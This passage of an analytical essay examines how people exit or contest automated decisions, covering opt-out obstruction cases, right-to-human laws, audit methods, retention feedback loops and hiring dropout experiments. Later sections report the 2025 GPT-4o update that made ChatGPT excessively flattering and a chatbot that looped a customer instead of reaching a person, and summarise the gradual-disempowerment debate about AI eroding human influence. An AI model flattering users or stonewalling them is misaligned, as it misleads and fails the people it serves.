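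| Reason for not complaining | Share of those who did not complain |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could | 31% |
| Did not know where or how | 27% |
| Did not think it serious enough | 20% |
| Saw no point | 18% |

The shares add up to 96%, so most people seem to have given one main reason. If so, nearly three in five stayed silent because they lacked information, and only one in five because the matter was minor. The table covers only about 110 people, so each share could easily be seven or eight points off. Fear isn't among the listed reasons, though people in the accompanying focus groups doubted that anyone would believe them. An organisation that receives few requests for review should at least find out why its own customers stay silent before concluding that they are satisfied.

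### Obstruction

An organisation can offer an exit and still make it tedious to use. The best-documented example is the feed without profiling that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer. In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this option on Facebook and Instagram. Bits of Freedom (2025) said that the option was behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them, and sometimes when the person just moved to another section.

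In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to keep it until the user changes it. The court held that making people choose again and again causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, though about 4% of them still had the old version in mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, so the outcome could still change. The group EDRi made a similar complaint about YouTube in March 2026, arguing that the option there is counter-intuitive and hard to reach (EDRi (2026)).

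Losing access to messages was a penalty for opting out and had nothing to do with profiling. Some drawbacks are harder to classify. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) interprets the duty to offer a version without profiling as also covering personalised advertising. Fortune (2024) reported that when Meta introduced less personalised ads in Europe in November 2024, people who chose them got ad breaks they could not skip for a few seconds. Less relevant ads are an unavoidable result of using less data, but Meta added the enforced pause, even if it did so to recover lost revenue. Similarly, a loan applicant who opts for a human decision has to wait for one, but a higher interest rate would be something the lender added.

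Identity checks are another obstacle. The GDPR lets an organisation ask for more proof of identity only when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. A driver who is logged in has usually given enough proof. After a deactivation, however, she may be unable to log in, and if the review form is inside the app, she can't use it to contest the decision. The form needs to work from outside the account.

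California has penalised companies for making it hard to opt out of data sales. In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay the California Privacy Protection Agency $632,500, partly because it had demanded more personal details than it needed from people opting out. Two months later the clothing retailer Todd Snyder agreed to pay about $345,000. Its opt-out tool had not worked for 40 days, and the company had relied on a vendor without checking that the tool worked.

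Chatbots can obstruct people in a newer way, by offering a route to a human that doesn't work. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Amy Pollick sought help from PayPal after hackers emptied her account. The company's automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She accepted, and it made the same offer again. This happened four times. The loop may have been a fault rather than a policy, but either way it brought her no closer to a human. A company that logged only whether the assistant had offered a human would count these as four successes.

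### The right to reach a person in customer service

There was no automated refusal for Pollick to contest, so most laws on automated decisions would not have helped her. Elliott objects that these laws all depend on whether a decision is "significant", and argues that anyone who wants to talk to a person should be able to. A few customer-service laws come closer to providing that.

In the EU, Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, and member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the customer can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The human must use the same language as the company's pre-contractual information. The right covers only explanation of the product, so it does not oblige anyone to reconsider a refusal. Where another EU law has its own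 rules on explaining a product, as the Consumer Credit Directive does, those rules apply instead. The loan applicant would therefore probably rely on that directive's right to review.

Spain's customer service law of December 2025 (Law 10/2025) goes further. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. They may not rely on automated systems alone, and must connect callers to a person on request, normally within three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, so there is no evidence yet on whether they comply.

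American rules depend on the sector. California bars health insurers from refusing care on the basis of an algorithm alone, and Georgia and Utah passed related laws in 2026. Georgia's, which takes effect in 2027, requires a human to review and approve every refusal. These rules protect patients without their having to ask, but they don't help anyone reach customer service. In August 2024, the Biden administration promised a federal rule that would have let customers reach a person by pressing one button. Elliott reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was supposed to write the rule, never proposed one. A Senate bill from July 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before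 then.

The main objection to a general right is cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company handles 100,000 contacts a month and that a human costs €5.50 more per contact than a chatbot. If 15% of customers ask for a person, the right costs €82,500 a month. A three-minute limit costs more, because the company has to staff for its busiest hour. Customers eventually pay for this, including those who were happy with the chatbot. Some may also wait longer, since a refused borrower may have to queue behind people asking about opening hours.

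Those are good reasons to limit the right, but hardly to do without it. If 2% of the contacts concern a contested decision, a blocked account or missing money, giving only those customers a human costs €11,000. Someone has to sort the contacts, though, and a chatbot that sorts them badly sends customers back into the loop. Printing a direct phone number on every refusal and suspension notice would be safer. Whoever answers must be able to pass the case to a reviewer, as at a benefits office.

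### Checks a regulator can run

A regulator should try the exits itself, because reading only a company's policies will miss most of the problems people have in finding and using them. Even professional audits can miss these problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audits that the Digital Services Act requires, quotes TikTok's auditors as saying they could not determine whether choosing an option had properly changed the recommendations throughout the period they examined. It adds that the audits overlooked how users experience the controls.

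The simplest check is a **test request**. Volunteers ask for a human, using real accounts or test accounts that the regulator has the power to demand, and record whether someone who can open the file replies. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, did something similar in 2020, when more than 500 volunteers tried to stop data brokers from selling their data. For about two in five of the brokers, at least one of three testers could not find the required link. A modest number of requests is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 60 requests all reach a human, the true rate is probably below 5%. If 12 of the 60 fail, it is probably between 12% and 32%.

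**Timed attempts** show how much work it takes to use the exit. The regulator can compare the clicks and minutes needed to accept an automated decision with those needed to contest it. The Amsterdam court made a similar comparison when it ordered Meta to make the feed option as easy to find as a control already on the screen. Testers should include people who use a screen reader, speak the language poorly, or have lost access to their account. They should also check a day later whether their choice is still in effect, and repeat the whole test every month. A monthly test could have caught a fault like Todd Snyder's while it was still happening.

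The company's logs can show where people drop out. If 1,000 people open the review form and only 300 submit it, someone should check the form for problems. The regulator can also compare price, waiting time and available features between people who use the exit and similar people who don't, to find penalties that aren't written in any policy.

The regulator can ask for a **randomised trial of the notice** to find out whether people who don't request a review are content with the decision. The company sends half of its refused applicants the usual letter and the other half a letter with a direct link to a reviewer. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 people ask for review after the usual letter, and 90 of every 1,000 after the letter with the link. This would suggest that about 60 in every 1,000 people who get the usual letter want a human reviewer but don't get as far as asking. If reviewers reverse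 a similar share of the refusals they review in both groups, the extra requests are as well founded as the others, and the company should send everyone the letter with the link.

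## Using departures and opt-outs as evidence about the system

One person's exit can help other people only if the organisation learns something from it. A lender has a reason to re-examine its model when a refused applicant asks for a review, but not when another applicant borrows from a different bank instead, even if the model made the same mistake in both cases.

Exits may provide evidence about a system's alignment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which the system satisfies what humans want. An exit is relevant to alignment if it shows that the system's objective differs from the interests of the people it judges, and if that information reaches someone who can change the system. The differences that matter are those that the purpose of the decision doesn't justify. A bank builds its model to refuse people who want a loan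 but wouldn't repay it, so refusing them doesn't count. The difference is unjustified if, for example, fraud software counts every fraudster it misses but gives no weight to the week's income that an honest driver loses.

### What an exit can show

How strongly an exit suggests a mistake depends on who else would have done the same thing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

When someone leaves or opts out, the odds that the system misjudged them can be updated with this formula: *odds of a mistake afterwards = odds before × (share of misjudged people who act this way ÷ share of correctly judged people who do)*.

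Nearly everyone a bank refuses either goes elsewhere or gives up. Wrongly and correctly refused people are about equally likely to leave, so a departure doesn't change the odds that the refusal was a mistake. In the earlier loan example, by contrast, wrongly refused people were 2.7 times as likely as correctly refused people to ask for a review, so a request raised the chance of a mistake from 20% to 40%.

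An exit also has to pass some practical tests before anyone can use it as evidence.

| Test | Leaving | Opt-out | Request for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visibility:** does the organisation notice? | Often not, if the person was never a customer | Yes, if it logs requests | Yes, with the file attached |
| **Cause:** does it know why? | Only if it asks | Rarely, unless the person has to give grounds | Usually, because the person says what is wrong |
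| **Delay:** how soon does it find out? | Weeks to years later | Before the decision | Days or weeks after the decision |
| **Who leaves:** do these people resemble the others affected? | They have better alternatives | They know about the system and distrust it | They know about the review and have time to ask |
| **Incentive:** does the operator gain by responding? | Only if it loses something | It may gain more by discouraging requests | The same, unless a law requires an answer |

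Delay can make it hard to tell what caused a departure. If drivers take three months to move to a rival, those who leave in June are reacting to what the software did in March, and a platform that updates its software every month may blame the wrong version. It can also be unclear when someone counts as having left. *State of AI* (2026), a study of language model use on the OpenRouter platform, counts users as retained if they return in a later month, even after a period of inactivity, and finds that some models regain users who had left.

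The operator has a financial reason to respond to departures if

*n × m > F*,

where *n* is the number of people a fix would keep, *m* is what each of them is worth to the operator, and *F* is the cost of the fix. Suppose that correcting a model costs €60,000 and would keep 500 borrowers. If each is worth €200 to the lender, the correction pays for itself. If each is worth €50, it doesn't, although the borrowers' reasons for leaving are just as good. For a benefit agency, *m* can be negative, because a claimant who gives up saves it money.

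### How a system can look better as people leave

Departures can also change the system, if it learns from the people who stay. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) provides the standard model of this. In the model, a service such as a speech recogniser regularly retrains on data from its current users, and it works better for some groups of users than for others. "Loss" is a measure of how badly the service works for someone.

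The people in a group next period are those who stay plus those who arrive:

*next size = current size × retention + arrivals*.

Retention, the share of a group's users who stay, falls as the group's loss rises. If the service trains its model to minimise the average loss over current users, each group influences the model in proportion to its share of those users. A small group therefore has little influence and tends to have a higher loss, so more of its members leave and its influence shrinks further.

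A small example shows how fast this can go. A model has to choose one setting, *θ*, for everybody. A large group of 900 people is best served by a setting of 0 and a small group of 100 by a setting of 1. Each person's loss is the squared distance from their best setting, and retention is 1 minus the loss. In each period, 9 people join the large group and 10 join the small one. If *s* is the small group's share of users, the average loss is

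*(1 − s) × θ² + s × (1 − θ)²*,

which is lowest when *θ = s*.

The model starts at 0.1, so the small group's loss is 0.9², or 0.81. Of its 100 members, 19 stay and 10 new people join, which brings the group to 29. In the large group, 9 people leave and 9 join. The model then retrains on the remaining and new members, 929 people in total.

| Period | Large group | Small group | Loss, large group | Loss, small group | Average loss | Users who stay |
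|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 91% |
| After one period | 900 | 29 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| After two periods | 908 | 12 | 0.0002 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 99% |

The two figures an operator would normally watch have both improved, with average loss falling by almost nine-tenths and overall retention rising from 91% to 99%. But the small group is worse off than at the start, and nearly all of its remaining members are newcomers who are about to leave. If the operator kept the original weights of 90% and 10%, it would see average loss rise from 0.090 to 0.095 and then to 0.098.

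The example is extreme because the groups want opposite things and the model can't tell them apart. But a milder version of the problem can arise without an initial imbalance. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups started at equal size, and the model was about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more influence, and after 500 rounds the other had almost disappeared from the data.

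Their remedy is to train for the worst-served group instead of the average user. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only the minimum size of group to protect. The method minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of users within a set distance of the actual mix. If that distance is large enough to include a population made up only of the small group, the method also limits that group's loss. In practice, training gives no weight to users whose loss is below a cutoff and extra weight to the largest losses above it.

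Hashimoto and colleagues tried this on an autocomplete tool. They recruited 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English, then asked them whether they would keep using the tool. In simulations based on the answers, the method raised retention for the African-American English group from 0.70 to 0.85 and only slightly reduced it for the Standard American English group. The workers reported only what they intended to do, and they did not have to speak the dialect they typed.

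The remedy has a much larger downside in the numerical example. It would put the setting at 0.5, which gives everyone a loss of 0.25. After one period, the small group would fall to 85 people instead of 29, but the large group would fall to 684. A commercial operator would be unlikely to choose this, and would do better to find out what distinguishes the groups or to send people whom the model serves badly to a human.

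Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call the method unsuitable for loans, admissions and criminal justice, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have historically faced discrimination. It can also treat bad data as if it came from a badly served minority. Lending is harder still because a lender refuses the people it serves worst and so gets no repayment data from them, whereas a speech recogniser does get data from the users it serves worst.

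According to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), a fairness measure has to match the reason people leave if it is to keep them from leaving. If qualified people leave because the system wrongly refuses them, equalising the rate of wrongful refusals across groups preserves the mix of groups better than the alternatives tested. An organisation therefore needs to know why people leave to choose the right measure. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports that methods that model participation over time typically do better than those that only balance performance between groups.

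A group can also do badly without anybody leaving, so a steady number of users doesn't prove that a system serves all of them. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training can produce a model that mostly learns the majority's traits, and derives a minimum amount of additional training needed to correct this. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models trained on people's preferences, and proposes scoring each answer against the standards of its own preference group.

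### When people can choose another provider

The 2018 model has only one provider, so people who leave it drop out of the model. The outlook is better with several providers. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) assume that each group moves towards whichever provider serves it best, while each provider retrains on the people it has. They prove that, under these assumptions, total loss across all people never rises. Apart from unusual ties, the market settles only when each group uses a single provider.

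Suppose a second provider enters the example with a setting of 0.6. The small group's loss there is 0.16, compared with 0.81 at the first provider, so it moves. The large group stays. Once both providers have retrained, the first is at 0, the second is at 1, and nobody suffers any loss. Departures solve the problem here even though neither provider learns why people left.

The result is about total loss. When Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups choosing among providers, adding providers reduced the total loss but left some groups worse served than before. There is no limit to how badly the worst-off group can do, because a very small group hardly affects the total. The model also assumes that people can tell how well each provider would serve them and can move freely. A refused borrower can do neither, and if the lenders share a score, none of them can specialise in borrowers whose scores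 are wrong.

Habit can also undo much of the benefit of competition. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models people who pick a familiar provider with some probability and otherwise pick the one that serves them best. The researchers prove that when habit decides at least half of the choices, a provider in some markets can serve its own users perfectly and the rest of the population arbitrarily badly, even though a single model could have served everyone well. They call this the overspecialization trap. People the provider serves badly don't choose it, so it never sees them and can't learn to serve them better. The proof doesn't show how common such markets are.

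As a remedy, Narang and colleagues propose that a provider query its rivals' models about people who don't use its own, and train partly on the answers. This narrowed the gap in their experiments on film ratings, census data and product reviews. It works if the rivals are good, for example if one is a known market leader. A lender that copied the market leader's score would learn about people it had never lent to, but it would also copy the leader's mistakes about them, spreading those errors to a second lender.

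Changes in who remains can also mislead people who study a service from outside. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) attributes shifts in polarisation over years of political discussion on Reddit to which users stayed, rather than to users changing their minds. Of the 56,111 users who had been active, the 23,540 who stayed looked little like the wider population. Users' activity levels were a much better predictor of whether they stayed than their opinions were. Similarly, if a lender surveys only its current borrowers, a rise in satisfaction may mean only that dissatisfied borrowers have left.

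### Why applicants abandon an interview

Employers can at least count the applicants who drop out, and an experiment can show what made them leave. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. They told 3,296 applicants they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned them to different next steps.

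| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live online interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview with no interviewer | 2,535 | 40% |

Compared with clicking a link, the live interview reduced the number who continued by 20%, and the recorded interview reduced it by 53%. If an employer used only recorded interviews, 60 of every 100 applicants would drop out. Based on the comparison groups, 15 of them would probably have dropped out anyway, another 17 would have avoided a live interview too, and the other 28 were put off by the recorded format. The split between the 17 and the 28 is rough because the live group had only 94 people. Without the comparison groups, the employer might attribute all 60 departures to the technology.

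The recorded interviews also differed in whether an AI or the hiring team would score them, and the invitation told applicants which. Completion was 3 percentage points lower with AI scoring, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. Most of the applicants who left were therefore not rejecting judgment by an AI, even though an AI would have judged about half of them.

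Women and men were about equally likely to confirm their interest by clicking the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. The extra loss among women narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

The employer also lost many of its best applicants, though not a clearly larger share of them than of other applicants. Among the tenth with the highest CV scores, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed a recorded interview, a fall of 52%. The fall was 59% among the tenth with the most experience and 50% among people in managerial jobs or above. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes the losses as concentrated among the most qualified, but these figures don't support that claim. They do show that recorded interviews didn't filter out weak applicants in particular.

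Avery and colleagues had both the AI and professional recruiters score all 1,019 usable recorded interviews, which let them partly check whether women left because the AI judged them unfairly. The AI scored women about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the recruiters did. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. The AI's scores also predicted who would have a new job a year later better than the recruiters' did, though both predicted it weakly. An employer that reacted to women's departures by replacing the AI with recruiters would probably have shortlisted fewer women. However, nobody scored the women who left, so the tool might have treated them differently.

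To find out why people left, the researchers asked 606 others with suitable skills to imagine being invited to either a recorded or a live interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for a live one). They also thought the employer had invited a larger share of applicants (35% rather than 21%), so they expected more competition. They didn't expect the recorded interview to take more effort, and unease about technology did not explain their answers. If real applicants reason the same way, an employer could keep more of them by inviting fewer people and telling them so, but not by retraining the scoring model.

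Even detailed records may not show why people left. In the hiring experiments where only a quarter of applicants completed an AI interview, Aka and colleagues found that education, experience, gender and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of the dropouts had reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it. If most of the dropouts had left for better offers, we would expect their figure to be higher. Aka and colleagues think the main difference was that people who completed the interview were more motivated to find a job. The data are also consistent with the process having discouraged some of the dropouts, who then applied less elsewhere.

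### Complaints where leaving is hard

A complaint usually comes with a reason, so its cause is easier to identify than the cause of a departure. Complaints may also be more useful than departures where people have few alternatives. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) tested this idea in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, using tweets sent to major American airlines. Airlines received more tweets when their punctuality fell, especially in markets where they operated a large share of the flights. They were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets.

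They explain voice as a relational contract, an informal understanding that both sides keep because they expect to deal with each other again. The passenger complains and stays, and the airline does something to keep the passenger's future business. Such an arrangement is more likely in a concentrated market, which supports Hirschman's suspicion that closing off exit can strengthen voice.

The finding applies best to people whose business the organisation wants. A driver with a good record on the dominant platform is in roughly the same position as a frequent flyer. A driver whom the platform has already deactivated has less to bargain with, and a benefit claimant brings in no revenue. Passengers also know when their flight is late, whereas an applicant may not know that a model misjudged them. Nor does replying to a passenger's tweet make later flights more punctual. A better measure for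 automated decisions is how often complaints lead to a change in the model or the rules, because an organisation can easily answer every message without changing either.

### Retention as a target

Many online services treat retention as a measure of success. For example, *SERM* (2026) reports that, in a live test, its model for ranking search results raised the share of users who came back within 14 days by 0.0359% and reduced negative feedback by 1.2%. The increase in returning users is at most 36 people per 100,000.

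An average gain of that size could hide a large loss. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 users speak a minority language, and that the new model drives away 100 of them. If it keeps an extra 136 of the other 99,000, the test still shows a net gain of 36. In the example with two groups, overall retention rose to 99% because the unhappy users had gone. Lock-in also raises retention. A platform that doesn't let drivers transfer their ratings will keep more drivers without treating any of them better.

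People can also return to a system that serves them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which included users' ratings of individual answers. This wasn't strictly optimising for retention, but relying on retention can lead to the same mistake, because a flattered user may both rate an answer highly and come back for more.

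When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, some users campaigned to keep it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of this Keep4o movement, argues that a model's value to people partly develops as they learn to work with it. A replacement that is better on average can therefore disrupt the value some users have developed. The campaign was evidence that the change had hurt these users, but it couldn't show whether GPT-4o had been good for them, since people can miss a model because it flattered them as well as because it was useful.

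Retention is a flawed target for a lender or employer because it doesn't count the applicants they refuse. If a bank measures how many of its borrowers return for a second loan, for example, it can improve the figure by refusing anyone who looks likely to complain.

### If institutions stop needing people

Under the inequality *n × m > F*, the operator responds only while the people who leave are worth something to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar dependence in economies, states and cultures. They argue that people influence these institutions explicitly, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and implicitly, because the institutions can't function without human workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, they argue, institutions will depend less on people, and both kinds of influence will weaken.

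Their historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and so has less need of its citizens' consent. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. They also point out that officials can question an order or refuse to carry it out. Michigan's unemployment agency, which automated fraud findings partly because its staff hesitated to make them, is a small example of what can happen without that check.

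Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and people who depend on state payments have less leverage over the state. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose influence as a result, even if each AI system does what its operator asks. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and suggest starting by measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

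In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding into disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI may itself provoke major conflict before the technology arrives. The history of Robodebt partly supports both views. Claimants and lawyers stopped the scheme through the courts, but this took more than four years and depended on the government still obeying court rulings.

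*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises a different objection, about the mechanism. It accepts that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive and that this constraint would disappear. But its author doubts that people would lose control unless the AI systems were misaligned or a few humans seized power, since people could own capital and have AI systems invest it for them. In the discussion thread *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors replies that income from capital or taxes depends on the state continuing to enforce property rights. Another defender adds that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but couldn't if AI had taken the jobs.

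Commenters in the thread also disagree about whom an institution's AI would serve. The paper's defenders expect it to serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge approve whatever it recommends, much as the British monarch formally approves laws. Critics ask why leaders would not notice this and change the AI's goals, and one points out that kings lost their power through revolts and executions rather than gradually and unnoticed. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* complains that readers often accept that AI could make human labour less important, then avoid the implications for states and culture.

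The objections make permanent disempowerment look less inevitable, and evidence from loan refusals can't settle the dispute about it. The narrower claim, that institutions respond less to people they don't need, doesn't depend on a forecast. Benefit claimants and applicants whom a bank doesn't want are already in this position. Their departures won't put pressure on anyone, so a law has to supply the incentive, for example by requiring the organisation to investigate repeated complaints and publish what it changed.

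### What to record

An organisation that wants to learn from exits needs more than a count of them.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Model version, threshold and date of each decision | Linking a late departure to the version that caused it |
| Number of people at each step, starting with everyone eligible or invited | Seeing where people drop out |
| Outcomes weighted by the original mix of people | Noticing when an average improves only because a group has left |
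| The person's reason, in their own words | Separating a wrong result from a dislike of the format, the wait or the use of AI |
| The result of each review, and the ground for it | Finding errors that affect other people too |
| Who received the findings, and what they changed | Checking that the information reached someone with power over the system |

People who leave rarely fill in a form, so the organisation should contact a random sample of them. If it reaches 100 people and 30 describe an error they can document, the true share among everyone who left is probably between 22% and 40%. This assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't, so the organisation should also record how many it failed to reach. When it adds a new hiring step, it should give a random group of applicants the old process for comparison. Without such a group, Avery and colleagues could not have separated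 the effect of recorded interviews from ordinary loss of interest.

A lender can also test its refusals directly. Suppose it approves 200 randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, each with a 7% chance of default according to its model. If the model is right, about 14 will default, though any number from 7 to 21 would be unsurprising. If only 4 do, the model is too pessimistic about people like them. At €5,000 per default, the expected losses are €70,000, before counting interest from the other loans. For a large lender, that may be a reasonable price for information that counting departures could not provide. The applicants must be able to afford the loans, since a default also harms the borrower.

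These records also show who opted out, so the team that studies exits should keep the records away from anyone who decides cases, for the reason explained in the *Choice as Signal* model. The team should also avoid reporting figures for groups so small that someone could identify their members.

The findings should go regularly to a named person who can change the model, the threshold or the vendor, and who must record what they changed or why they changed nothing. In a benefit agency, that person shouldn't be responsible for a budget that is easier to meet when claimants give up.
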